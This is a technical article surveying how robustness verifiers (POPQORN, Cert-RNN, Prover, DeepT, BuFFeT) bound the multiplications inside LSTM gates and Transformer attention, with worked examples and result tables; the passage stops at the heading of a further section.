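Between 2019 and 2021, three verifiers (POPQORN, Prover and Cert-RNN) bounded the products in LSTM cells. The operands of these products are mostly outputs of a sigmoid or a tanh, and all three verifiers use the shape of these functions to get tighter bounds than the operands' intervals alone would allow.

Linear bound propagation needs bounds in terms of the pre-activations, the values that enter the sigmoid and the tanh, because these are linear in the previous output and the current input. In these terms, an LSTM has two kinds of product. The input gate times the block input has the form $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, as does the output gate times the tanh of the cell state. The forget gate times the previous cell state has the form $\sigma(x)\,c$.

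### Two ways to bound a gated product

A verifier can bound $\sigma(x)$ and $\tanh(y)$ separately by lines and then apply McCormick's inequalities to their product. It can also bound the surface $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ directly, with one plane below it and one above.

To compare the two, let $x$ and $y$ lie in $[-2, 2]$ and require the two planes to be parallel. Then $\sigma(x)$ ranges from 0.119 to 0.881 and $\tanh(y)$ from −0.964 to 0.964, so multiplying these intervals bounds $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ between −0.849 and 0.849.

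Bounding the curves first gives the band $0.241\,y \pm 0.509$. The equal mixture of the McCormick planes keeps the product within 0.367 of $\tfrac12\tanh(y)$, where 0.367 is the two operands' radii multiplied together. The line $0.482\,y$ then replaces $\tanh(y)$ with an error of at most 0.283, and the factor of $\tfrac12$ halves both the slope and this error.

Bounding the surface directly gives a band that is 18% narrower. The surface always lies between $0.119\tanh(y)$ and $0.881\tanh(y)$, and the best pair of parallel planes around it is about $0.265\,y \pm 0.417$.

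The two-step band is wider because it adds two maximum errors that occur at different points. The product error is largest at $y = \pm 2$, where the line meets the tanh, and the line's error is largest near $y = \pm 0.9$. The reduction is smaller if the planes can tilt independently, with the average distance between the best lower and upper planes falling by 10%, from 0.83 to 0.75.

The forget-gate product multiplies a sigmoid by the cell state, so it contains only one activation function. The two-step method multiplies the error of the sigmoid's linear bound by a bound on the cell state, which makes the result looser when the state is large.

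### POPQORN: planes by gradient descent

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) presented *POPQORN*, which they describe as the first method with guaranteed robustness bounds for recurrent networks. It bounds each surface directly between a pair of planes. A valid pair always exists, since the constant planes at the surface's minimum and maximum bound it. To find a better pair, POPQORN solves a constrained optimization problem over the three coefficients of each plane by gradient descent.

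The verifier then works backwards from the output. It replaces the product of the output gate and the cell state with a plane, which is linear in the output gate's pre-activation and the cell state. Substituting the definition of the cell state introduces the other two products. Replacing these with planes as well makes the expression linear in the current input and the previous states. Repeating this for every time step gives a linear bound in the inputs.

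The search for planes makes the method slow. Each hidden unit has three products per time step and each product needs two planes, so an LSTM with 32 units and 14 steps needs 2,688 planes for each radius in the binary search. On a server with 16 GPUs, Ko and colleagues needed about 4 hours to certify 1,000 samples on LSTMs with 4 steps (about 230 GPU-seconds per sample) and a day on LSTMs with 14 steps (about 1,400 GPU-seconds per sample).

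They tested networks that read an MNIST image of a handwritten digit as a sequence of slices. The table gives average radii for networks with 32 hidden units when every pixel may change. The attack columns give the size of a perturbation that an attack used to change the prediction, so the true radius lies between the certified radius and that size.

| Time steps | Plain RNN, certified | Plain RNN, attack | LSTM, certified | LSTM, attack |
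|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.256 | 0.0202 | 0.255 |
| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.242 | 0.0165 | 0.264 |
| 14 | 0.0083 | 0.289 | 0.0099 | 0.315 |

For the LSTM, the attack radius is 13 times the certified radius at 4 steps and 32 times at 14 steps. Most of this gap seems to come from relaxing many steps in a row and from closer adversarial examples that the attack missed. The products are probably not the main reason, because a plain RNN, which applies a tanh to a linear function at each step and multiplies no variables, has slightly higher ratios of 13 and 35.

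Ko and colleagues also certified one input position at a time. For an LSTM that classifies questions by type, they computed the radius within which each word's embedding could move without changing the predicted type. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location.

### Cert-RNN: planes by formula

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) computes the planes from formulas instead of searching for them. It distinguishes nine cases for $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ and three for $\sigma(x)\,c$, according to the bounds on the operands, and gives the planes' coefficients for each case.

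Cert-RNN represents the possible values as a zonotope. Each variable is a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms, each ranging over $[-1, 1]$. Variables can share noise terms, which captures how they vary together. Linear operations are exact. For a nonlinear operation, Cert-RNN bounds the output between two parallel planes, and half the vertical distance between them becomes the weight of a new noise term. The formulas for the planes are designed to keep this weight small.

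Du and colleagues also built a version that bounds the curves first, then bounds their product with the equal mixtures of McCormick planes from the example above. It introduces three new noise terms for each $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, whereas the direct version needs only one. The two versions otherwise work alike, so comparing them shows how much bounding the surface directly helps in a real network.

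The table gives results for LSTMs with 32 hidden units on a dataset that records digits as pen strokes. Only one time step may change at a time, and the radius given is for the most sensitive step. Average running times in minutes are in brackets.

| Time steps | POPQORN | Cert-RNN, curves first | Cert-RNN, surface directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 (46.8) | 0.0132 (0.9) | 0.0187 (2.7) |
| 2 | 0.0147 (150) | 0.0132 (2.5) | 0.0176 (8.4) |
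| 4 | 0.0093 (552) | 0.0071 (7.6) | 0.0095 (29.2) |
| 7 | 0.0054 (1,523) | 0.0031 (20.8) | 0.0056 (91.0) |

Bounding the surface directly increases the radius by 42% at one step and by 81% at seven. Both gains are much larger than the 18% on the single box, because wider bands at each step also widen the intervals that the next step's planes depend on. Direct bounding takes three to four times as long.

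Cert-RNN's gain in radius over POPQORN is 23% at one step but only 4% at seven. It remains much faster at both lengths, by a factor of about 18 at one step according to the table (23 according to the paper's text) and 17 at seven.

Du and colleagues attribute their larger radii to the zonotope, which keeps relations between variables, and say that POPQORN loses these relations because it relies on interval arithmetic. *RNN-Guard* (2023), a later defence for recurrent networks, also describes POPQORN as interval bound propagation. But the method that Ko and colleagues published carries linear bounds back to the input, so it keeps relations too. The curves-first version is also evidence against the explanation, because it uses the same zonotopes but has smaller radii than POPQORN in every row. Keeping relations in a zonotope is therefore not enough to produce larger radii when the planes are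 loose.

For text, Du and colleagues certified LSTMs with 32 hidden units that classify film reviews, toxic comments and malicious web addresses. The reviews averaged about 22 words, the comments 34 words and the web addresses 48 characters. In the same order, the average radii were 0.0080, 0.0117 and 0.0097, and the running times were 41, 65 and 164 hours. They report no results for POPQORN on these LSTMs because it needed more than 24 hours for a single word.

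They also observe that plain RNNs have larger certified radii than LSTMs on the same data, and suspect that the error from the multiplications builds up from step to step. The plain RNNs did have larger radii on the text datasets, reaching 0.0207 on film reviews. On the pen strokes, however, the LSTM had the larger radius in four of the five pairs with the same number of steps and units. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the multiplications, because the two networks may also differ in their actual robustness.

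### Prover: planes by linear programming

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents Prover, which fits planes to sampled points and then corrects the planes. The lower plane $Ax + By + C$ should have the smallest average gap to the surface. Requiring it to stay below the surface at every point of the box would impose infinitely many constraints, so Prover draws 100 random points and solves a linear program for $A$, $B$ and $C$ that minimizes the total gap at these points while keeping the plane below the surface at each of them.

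The plane may still rise above the surface between the sampled points, which would make the bound unsound. Prover therefore computes the minimum $\Delta$ of the surface minus the plane over the whole box and adds it to $C$. If the plane was too high somewhere, $\Delta$ is negative and the plane moves down by exactly the necessary amount. The minimum must occur at a corner of the box or at a point where a derivative is zero, and LSTM products have only a few such points.

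For $\sigma(x)\,y$, no such point lies inside the box. The function is linear in $y$ and its slope in $y$ changes with $x$, so any interior point with zero derivatives is a saddle. Along the edges where $x$ is fixed, the function is linear, so its minimum there is at a corner. This leaves the two edges where $y$ is fixed, on which the condition is the quadratic equation $s(1-s) = A/y$, with $s = \sigma(x)$.

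For $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, all four edges lead to quadratic equations, and the interior must be checked too. Setting both derivatives to zero and eliminating $\tanh(y)$ gives

$$s\,(1-s)^2\,(s - B) = A^2,$$

which has at most four solutions. Prover evaluates the gap at all the candidates and takes the smallest. Earlier work by some of the same researchers on image rotations and similar changes had used sampling in the same way but needed an expensive branch-and-bound search for the offset.

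As with the McCormick planes, more than one plane can have the smallest average gap. The linear program in effect maximizes the plane's height at the centre of the box. For $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ on $[-1, 1]^2$, a plane below the surface can reach at most −0.176 at the centre. Many planes reach this height, because a plane that touches the surface at the corners $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ can tilt about the line through them without rising above the surface.

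Prover's second stage chooses bounding planes to suit the property being verified. The verifier divides the box along each diagonal, which gives four overlapping triangles, and fits one plane to samples from each. With the plane for the whole box, this gives five candidates each for the lower and upper bounds. Every candidate is valid on the whole box, so any weighted average with positive weights that sum to one is also valid. Gradient descent adjusts these weights for all products at once to raise the lower bound on the correct class's lead over a rival class. The search stops as soon as this bound is positive, and Prover repeats it for each rival class.

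Ryou and colleagues compared three methods on ten MNIST images, using an LSTM with 32 units and 7 steps. For a change to the first step, Prover took 65 seconds per image with the linear program alone and 348 seconds with the weighted candidates, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds. Both versions of Prover certified larger radii than POPQORN. Du and colleagues compared Cert-RNN only with POPQORN, so it cannot be ranked against Prover from the published tests.

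The next table shows the share of 100 correctly classified MNIST images that Prover certified when every pixel may change by 0.01.

| Steps | Units | LSTM layers | Linear program only | Weighted candidates | Seconds, weighted candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92% | 93% | 27.0 |
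| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

Wider layers increase running time but don't reduce precision. More time steps reduce precision a lot, and adjusting the weights by gradient descent recovers only part of the loss. Additional LSTM layers also reduce precision when the linear program is used alone, but adjusting the weights recovers all of it. Ryou and colleagues suggest that this is because deeper networks give gradient descent more weights to adjust. On the two-layer network, at a perturbation of 0.013, adjusting the weights raised the certified share from 39% to 89%.

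Prover also certified speech classifiers, which POPQORN was too slow to handle. One had two LSTM layers of 50 units and distinguished 35 spoken words with 80% accuracy. Prover certified 75% of the recordings against perturbations of −110 decibels and 46% at −100 decibels, where the perturbation's peak is one hundred-thousandth of the signal's. The largest network had four LSTM layers of 256 units and recognized six activities from motion sensor data.

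Speech processing adds another product, because computing the power spectrum squares each frequency component. Prover bounds the square above by the chord and below by a tangent, which avoids the loss from treating the two equal operands as independent. The tangent must also stay positive, because the spectrum then goes through a logarithm. On a second speech dataset, of spoken digits, replacing the linear bounds for the squares and logarithms with intervals reduced the certified share from 70% to 20% at −80 decibels.

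### How a gate damps and adds error

A sigmoid gate always lies between 0 and 1, so multiplying by it shrinks any error already present in the other operand. The gate's own uncertainty has the opposite effect. Suppose a forget gate $f$ has centre $f_0$ and radius $r_f$, and the cell state $c$ has centre $c_0$ and radius $r_c$. If the interval of $c$ does not cross zero, the radius of $fc$ is exactly

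$$f_0\,r_c + |c_0|\,r_f.$$

The first term is the old error, which the gate damps. The second is new error, proportional to the size of the cell state. An LSTM that counts something over a long sequence can have a large state, so even a small uncertainty in the gate can add significant error.

The table shows both terms for a cell state in $[2.5, 3.5]$, which has radius 0.5. In each row, the gate's pre-activation has radius 1.

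| Pre-activation | Gate centre | Gate radius | Old error | New error | Radius of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−5, −3] | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| [3, 5] | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

A nearly shut gate removes almost all the existing error along with the memory. When nearly open, the gate keeps the memory and adds little error, but it also leaves most of the existing error in place. The half-open gate is the worst case here. It halves the existing error, but the sigmoid is steepest in the middle, so uncertainty in the gate adds more error than the halving removes. With a cell state in $[0, 1]$, the same half-open gate would reduce the radius from 0.5 to about 0.37.

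Damping therefore helps only if the gate stays clearly below one and its uncertainty is small relative to the state. The gate also depends on the previous output, so an error in that output widens the gate's interval at the next step. This fits the measurements in all three papers, where certified radii or rates fall as the number of time steps grows, even though every gate is below one. Ko et al. and Ryou et al. both found smaller certified radii for changes to early steps than for changes to late ones. Ryou et al. attribute this to the error that a change in the first step accumulates through the later steps.

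### Gates in the GRU

The products in the GRU have the same kinds of surface as those in the LSTM. The GRU's update $g\,h + (1-g)\,\tilde h$ contains two products that share the gate $g = \sigma(x)$. Since $1 - \sigma(x) = \sigma(-x)$ and the candidate is $\tilde h = \tanh(y)$, the second product is $\sigma(-x)\tanh(y)$, which is the LSTM surface $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ with the sign of $x$ reversed. The first product and the reset gate's product both have the form $\sigma(x)\,c$.

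The one-product form, $\tilde h + g\,(h - \tilde h)$, was the looser one with all four McCormick inequalities and no known relation between $h$ and $\tilde h$. With parallel planes, as in a zonotope, it is never looser and can be much tighter. Bounding the products by equal mixtures of McCormick planes gives both forms the same linear part,

$$g_0\,h + (1-g_0)\,\tilde h + (h_0 - \tilde h_0)(g - g_0),$$

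where the subscript 0 marks the centre of an interval. Only the error differs. With two products it is $r_g\,(r_h + r_{\tilde h})$, and with one it is $r_g\,r_d$, where $r_d$ is the radius of the difference $d = h - \tilde h$.

The radius $r_d$ is never larger than $r_h + r_{\tilde h}$, and it is smaller if the verifier tracks how the two states vary together. Let $g$ lie in $[0, 1]$ and both states in $[-1, 1]$. The two-product form has an error of 1. If shared noise terms bound $|h - \tilde h|$ by 0.4, the one-product form has an error of 0.2. The drawback is that the candidate's tanh no longer sits inside a product, so the verifier must bound it separately with lines and can no longer treat $\sigma(-x)\tanh(y)$ as one surface.

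Of the three verifiers, only POPQORN included a worked-out method for GRUs. Ko and colleagues derive the GRU bounds much as they do the LSTM bounds, and the final formula has the same form, minus the term for the initial cell state, but their main table of radii covers only plain RNNs and LSTMs. Ryou and colleagues say that Prover extends easily to GRUs, but they tested it only on LSTMs. Cert-RNN covers plain RNNs and LSTMs, as *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) also records. The survey lists one more method for recurrent networks from this period, Abstractive Recursive Certification.

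### What later tools do with LSTM gates

*STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) later certified systems that read text in photographs, such as number plates. Two of the three designs use one network to straighten the image, a convolutional network to extract features from left to right, and an LSTM to process the resulting sequence. For the LSTM, Shao et al. refer to earlier work that extended linear bound propagation to recurrent networks and speech recognition, a description that fits Prover. Their new bounds are for other parts of the system, including the softmax, where they use the fact that the outputs sum to one.

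In the straightening step, each pixel of the new image is a sum of terms that multiply an original pixel by a horizontal and a vertical weight, all three of which depend on the input. Shao and colleagues first bound each weight by lines and then apply bounds for multiplication. This is the curves-first method that the LSTM verifiers had improved on.

The branch-and-bound verifier of Shi, Jin and colleagues (2025) also handles LSTMs, and tightens the bounds by splitting the operands' intervals.

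In one of the text-reading designs, a second LSTM produces the letters one at a time. Its input at each step is an attention-weighted average of the image features. The attention weights depend on the LSTM's previous state, so an error in the gates at one step also affects the products of weights and features at the next.

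## Linear bounds for the products inside attention, 2020 to 2026

Queries, keys and values do not pass through a sigmoid or tanh that would limit their range, and attention contains too many products to search for each bounding plane as POPQORN does. Shi and colleagues, who built the first verifier for Transformers, therefore use a formula to compute each plane directly from the operands' intervals.

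### One attention head, step by step

The vector $x$ joins the embedding vectors of the one or few words in a sentence that may change. For every entry of every query, key and value, the verifier already has an interval and lower and upper bounds that are linear functions of $x$.

The scores come first. For a query entry $q$ in $[l_q, u_q]$ and a key entry $k$ in $[l_k, u_k]$, the verifier uses

$$l_k q + l_q k - l_q l_k \;\le\; qk \;\le\; u_k q + l_q k - l_q u_k,$$

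which are two of McCormick's four inequalities. It then replaces $q$ and $k$ with their own linear bounds in $x$, choosing the lower or the upper one by the sign of the coefficient. Adding the results for all $d_k$ products gives two linear functions of $x$ that bracket the score.

The vertical distance between the two planes is $(u_k - l_k)(q - l_q)$, whatever the value of the key entry. The bounds are tight where the query entry is at its lower limit and the distance is zero, and loosest at its upper limit, where the distance is $w_q w_k$.

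The verifier next bounds the exponential, which is convex, with a chord from above and a tangent from below. It later divides by the sum of the exponentials, so their lower bounds must stay positive over the score's interval $[l, u]$. The tangent at a point $d$ crosses zero at $d - 1$, so $d$ must be less than $l + 1$. Shi and colleagues prefer the midpoint of the interval for $d$, but use $l + 0.99$ when that is smaller.

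This keeps the lower bound barely positive. For a score in $[-1, 1]$, the tangent touches the exponential at $-0.01$ and falls to 0.01 at $-1$, where the exponential is 0.37. If a head attends to two tokens with such scores, the linear bounds put the sum of the exponentials as low as 0.02, although the true sum never falls below 0.74.

The softmax then divides each exponential by the sum. Shi and colleagues tried to bound the quotient directly with planes, but the smallest gap between the quotient and a plane can occur inside the box, so checking the corners is not enough. They instead bound the reciprocal of the sum, again with a chord above and a tangent below, and multiply it by the exponential using the same two planes as for the scores. In the two-token case, the reciprocal's upper limit is about 50 instead of 1.36. The upper bound on an attention weight can then exceed 1, even though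 attention weights never do.

The last step multiplies weights by values. For each output entry, the verifier bounds one product per token with the same planes and adds the bounds. This gives a pair of linear functions of $x$ for every output of the head.

Layer normalization, which follows attention in a Transformer, causes a similar problem. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so it multiplies by a reciprocal that depends on the input. If an entry's deviation from the mean can be positive or negative, the linear lower bound on the square of that deviation is 0. When there are many such entries, the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes small, and the upper bound on its reciprocal becomes large. Shi and colleagues removed the division from their models. On a one-layer classifier of Yelp reviews, this raised the average certified radius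 from 0.019 to 0.483 (in Euclidean distance) and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Most of their certificates, and those of the 2026 verifier BuFFeT, are therefore for Transformers with a simplified normalization.

### What "optimal" means for these planes

Shi and colleagues call their planes optimal by a criterion defined in an appendix to their paper. The optimal lower plane has the largest integral over the box of any plane that stays below the product. The difference between the product and any plane is a saddle, whose minimum over a box always occurs at a corner, so four inequalities, one at each corner, are enough to keep the plane below the product.

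The best plane must also touch the surface somewhere on the border of the box. If it touches along the edge $q = l_q$, the inequalities force the key's coefficient to equal $l_q$, and the integral is largest when the query's coefficient is $l_k$. These coefficients define the lower plane given earlier. If it touches along the edge $q = u_q$, the key's coefficient is $u_q$ and the query's is $u_k$, which gives McCormick's other lower plane. The two planes have equal integrals, and Shi and colleagues use the first.

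Their argument covers only planes that touch the surface strictly inside an edge, so it leaves out mixtures of the two planes, which touch only at two corners and have the same integral.

The criterion also weights every point of the box equally, although a query and a key that depend on the same word may reach only a small part of the box. It does not account for how the network later uses the score, a limitation that BuFFeT addressed six years later.

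### Forward through attention, backward elsewhere

CROWN works backwards from the quantity to be bounded. This is straightforward in most of a Transformer, because the feed-forward layers and the normalization treat each position separately. But in attention every output depends on every position, so a purely backward method needs on the order of $m^2 n^2$ coefficient matrices for a network with $m$ sub-layers and $n$ positions, one for each pair of positions and each pair of sub-layers.

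Shi and colleagues instead propagate bounds forward through attention. At every step inside the head, the verifier stores bounds that are linear in $x$, the embeddings of the words that may change. It still works backwards through the other layers, but when it reaches an attention layer, it substitutes the stored bounds and skips directly to the input. This reduces the number of matrices to the order of $m^2 n$. The reduction in computation is largest when few words may change, because each such word makes the stored matrices wider.

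Propagating bounds forward through the whole network would be faster still, but it gives looser bounds. At a linear layer with weights $W$, the forward method multiplies the difference between the upper and lower coefficients by $|W|$, so all contributions add up, while the backward method multiplies by $W$ itself, which lets contributions of opposite sign cancel.

The table compares the three options when one word is changed, with the size of the change measured in Euclidean distance. SST is a set of film-review sentences. Shi and colleagues cut the models' hidden sizes by 75% because the purely backward method needed too much computation at full size.

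| | Forward only | Backward only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, average certified radius | 0.599 | 0.947 | 0.946 |
| Yelp, seconds | 12.4 | 140.4 | 26.0 |
| SST, average certified radius | 0.366 | 0.439 | 0.439 |
| SST, seconds | 12.6 | 178.8 | 24.3 |

They also measured distance in two other norms, with similar results. The combined method took 24 to 27 seconds throughout, while the backward method took 140 to 181. The average radii differed by at most 0.2%, so handling attention forwards loses almost nothing on these small models.

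### Multiplying zonotopes

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) presented DeepT in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*. DeepT replaces the pairs of linear bounds with zonotopes, which consist of a centre and shared noise terms and which Cert-RNN had used for LSTMs. With zonotopes, only the nonlinear operations add error.

To see what happens in a product, write the operands as $a = a_0 + \sum_i a_i \varepsilon_i$ and $b = b_0 + \sum_i b_i \varepsilon_i$, with every $\varepsilon_i$ in $[-1, 1]$. Multiplying out gives

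$$ab = a_0 b_0 + \sum_i (a_0 b_i + b_0 a_i)\,\varepsilon_i + \Big(\sum_i a_i \varepsilon_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j b_j \varepsilon_j\Big).$$

The constant and the first sum already have the form of a zonotope. The last term is quadratic, so the verifier has to enclose it in an interval, which becomes a new noise term.

The fastest way to bound the quadratic term is to multiply the radii $r_a = \sum_i |a_i|$ and $r_b = \sum_i |b_i|$, which places the term between $-r_a r_b$ and $r_a r_b$. This gives the same band as the equal mixtures of McCormick's planes, and it does not account for the noise terms that the operands share.

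Expanding the quadratic term into pairs gives a tighter bound. A square $\varepsilon_i^2$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and a mixed product $\varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j$ in $[-1, 1]$, and the verifier can combine the coefficients of each pair before bounding it. For example, if $a = 2 + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ and $b = 1 + \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$, the quadratic term is $(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2) = \varepsilon_1^2 - \varepsilon_2^2$, because the mixed products cancel. It lies in $[-1, 1]$, whereas multiplying the radii gives $[-4, 4]$.

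| Method | Range for $ab$ | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the operands' intervals | [−4, 12] | 16 |
| Zonotope, radii multiplied | [−6, 10] | 16 |
| Zonotope, pairs expanded | [−3, 7] | 10 |
| True range | [−2, 6.25] | 8.25 |

Multiplying the radii doesn't narrow the range here, but the linear part still keeps the product's dependence on $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, which later layers can use.

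For a whole score, the verifier can first add up the coefficients of each pair of noise terms over all $d_k$ products. Terms from different products can then cancel, which no method that relaxes each product separately can achieve. The drawback is that 1,000 noise terms produce about 500,000 pairs for every score, and every nonlinear operation adds more noise terms.

DeepT extends the zonotope to a multi-norm zonotope, in which some noise terms obey a joint limit, such as a maximum Euclidean length. This suits embeddings that move within a ball. If the noise vector has length at most 1, the radius of $\sum_i a_i \varepsilon_i$ is the length of the coefficient vector, $\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}$. An ordinary zonotope must enclose the ball in a box, which gives a radius of $\sum_i |a_i|$. For an embedding with 256 entries, this is up to 16 times as large.

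Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the previous state of the art. They also certified Transformers against every combination of synonym substitutions in long word sequences. Enumerating the combinations would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

### Attention weights that sum to one

DeepT also treats the softmax differently from Shi and colleagues, so the factor of 28 does not measure the effect of the product rule alone. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) list two of the differences in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*. DeepT writes the weight of token $j$ as $1/\sum_l e^{s_l - s_j}$, where $s_l$ is the score of token $l$, which avoids multiplying an exponential by a reciprocal. It also constrains the weights to sum to one, which Shi and colleagues do not do.

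Ignoring that constraint widens the bounds on the head's output. With 20 tokens, weights in $[0.04, 0.06]$ and value entries in $[9, 11]$, the true output lies in $[9, 11]$, but bounding each product separately gives $[7.2, 13.2]$, three times as wide. The McCormick envelope gives the same range, because the extra width comes from letting all the weights rise together, not from the curvature of the products.

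The extra width grows with the distance of the values from zero, even if the values hardly vary. A simple change of form removes most of it. Since the weights $a_j$ sum to one,

$$\sum_j a_j v_j = c + \sum_j a_j (v_j - c)$$

for any constant $c$. With $c = 10$, each product lies in $[-0.06, 0.06]$ and the output in $[8.8, 11.2]$. This works well only if the values of the different tokens are close to each other. Otherwise the verifier needs the constraint itself.

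Wei and colleagues tightened the bounds on the weights. The older method composes linear bounds for the exponentials with linear bounds for the reciprocal. In tests on random inputs, the resulting upper bound on a small weight was at least ten times looser than a constant bound. Wei and colleagues write the weight as a single exponential, $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the logarithm of the sum $\sum_l e^{s_l - s_j}$. They derive curved bounds from this form, then replace each with one tangent plane, so the verifier linearizes once instead of twice.

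How much the softmax bounds help depends on the network. Wei and colleagues tested three attention networks for handwritten digits on 500 images each. On the middle-sized network, with pixel changes of up to 5/256, the share of images certified rose from 30.0% to 71.6%. On a Transformer for film reviews, the certified share never rose by more than 2.2 percentage points. The products were bounded the same way in every run, so the whole gain comes from the softmax. Wei and colleagues left tight convex bounds for the products as future work.

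### BuFFeT: choosing between the planes

Liu and colleagues took up the choice of plane in May 2026 with a verifier called BuFFeT. Besides the upper plane $U_1$ that Shi and colleagues use, they consider McCormick's other upper plane $U_2$:

$$U_1 = u_k q + l_q k - l_q u_k, \qquad U_2 = l_k q + u_q k - u_q l_k.$$

The smaller of the two is the tightest upper bound at each point, but it is not linear. Liu and colleagues write it with a ReLU:

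$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2).$$

An upper bound on this expression requires a lower bound on the ReLU, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) \ge \alpha t$ holds for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Substituting it gives the plane

$$(1 - \alpha)\,U_1 + \alpha\,U_2.$$

The lower bound works the same way, with its own $\alpha$. Setting both $\alpha$ values to 0 gives the planes of Shi and colleagues, and setting both to 1 gives the other pair.

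Any mixture of two valid planes is also valid, so soundness does not depend on the ReLU. The ReLU is useful because verifiers for ordinary networks already have methods for choosing such slopes. Prover had also mixed candidate planes for LSTM products and adjusted the mixing weights by gradient descent.

The choice matters in the following example. Let $t$ be an input in $[-1, 1]$, with $q = 1 + t$ and $k = 2 + t$. Then $q$ lies in $[0, 2]$, $k$ lies in $[1, 3]$, and $qk = 2 + 3t + t^2$. The two lower planes, $q$ and $3q + 2k - 6$, equal $1 + t$ and $1 + 5t$, so their mixture is $1 + (1 + 4\alpha)\,t$. The two upper planes coincide here. The rest of the network may also use $t$ directly, so the verifier may need a lower bound on $qk$ minus some multiple of $t$.

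| Quantity | True minimum | Bound with α = 0 | Bound with α = 1/2 | Bound with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $qk$ | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| $qk - 3t$ | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| $qk - 5t$ | 1 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Each row has a different best $\alpha$, even though all the mixtures have the same average gap over the box. For $qk - 3t$, even the best mixture gives a bound 1 below the true minimum.

#### A rule for α

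Liu and colleagues offer two ways to choose $\alpha$. The rule-based version, r-BuFFeT, uses a rule from ReLU verification. It computes the range $[l, u]$ of the ReLU's input, here $U_1 - U_2$, and sets $\alpha = 0$ if $|l| > |u|$ and $\alpha = 1$ if $|u| > |l|$. This choice minimizes the area between the ReLU and its linear bounds.

For products, the rule as written always ends in a tie, because the largest value of $U_1 - U_2$ computed from the operands' intervals is $w_q w_k$ and the smallest is $-w_q w_k$, whatever the intervals are. The same holds on the lower side. In the example, the ReLU's input is $4t$, which ranges from $-4$ to $4$, so the rule doesn't help choose $\alpha$, even though the best value varies from 0 to 1.

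Using the operands' dependence on the input would not break the tie in the first attention layer, because the queries and keys there are linear functions of the embeddings, and the ReLU's input is zero at the centre of the allowed region and symmetric around it. In deeper layers, the range of the ReLU's input could be asymmetric. The differences that Liu and colleagues measured between r-BuFFeT and the older planes must therefore come from asymmetric ranges or from how their program resolves ties.

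#### Optimizing α

The other version, o-BuFFeT, adjusts every $\alpha$ to raise the lower bound $M$ on the correct class's margin. It minimizes $\log(1 + e^{-M})$ with Adam, a standard optimizer for training neural networks, and stops as soon as $M$ is positive. Changing an $\alpha$ also changes the intervals in later layers, and automatic differentiation takes this into account. In a model with the original Transformer's dimensions, a 20-token sentence requires about 410,000 values of $\alpha$ for the scores of one layer.

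Liu and colleagues tracked the optimization for 1,000 steps on three problems. On one, the random initial values gave a much worse bound than the planes of Shi and colleagues. The bound became positive after about 100 steps but took about 600 to overtake the bound from the older planes. On another, the older planes could not prove the property, but o-BuFFeT proved it after about 800 steps.

Starting from $\alpha = 0$ and keeping the best bound found would guarantee a result at least as good as the older one. Liu and colleagues mention this kind of start as future work.

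#### The tests

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, five trained on SST and five on Yelp. Each set of five had Transformers with 1, 2, 3 and 6 layers and a TinyBERT, a compact language model with 4 layers. Each model had 140 tasks, for 1,400 in total. In each task, the verifier computes the certified radius for a change to one word's embedding, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes. They concede that the region within this radius may contain few embeddings of meaningful words.

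Both versions certified larger radii than the planes of Shi and colleagues on most tasks, and the advantage was larger for deeper models. The rule-based version did worse than those planes on some tasks with the six-layer Yelp model and with both TinyBERTs. The optimized version did worse on only one task, with the three-layer Yelp model.

The next table gives the average time in seconds for one task on SST.

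| Model | Shi and colleagues' planes | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

Across both datasets, o-BuFFeT took 34 to 97 times as long as the older planes, because each optimization step repeats the whole bound computation. This factor does not grow with depth.

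In an appendix, Liu and colleagues compared BuFFeT with the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues on the three-layer SST model. They fixed the radius and measured the average relative improvement in the lower bound on the margin. The better softmax bounds improved it by 1.2%, o-BuFFeT by 0.5%, and both together by 1.6%. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which supports their view that the two methods reduce different errors. In this one small test, however, improving the softmax bounds helped more than improving the choice of planes.

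Liu and colleagues call the 2020 verifier the state of the art and use it as their baseline. They cite DeepT but do not test against it, so their results do not show whether optimized planes certify larger radii than zonotopes do.

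## Gated feed-forward layers as quadratic functions of their input

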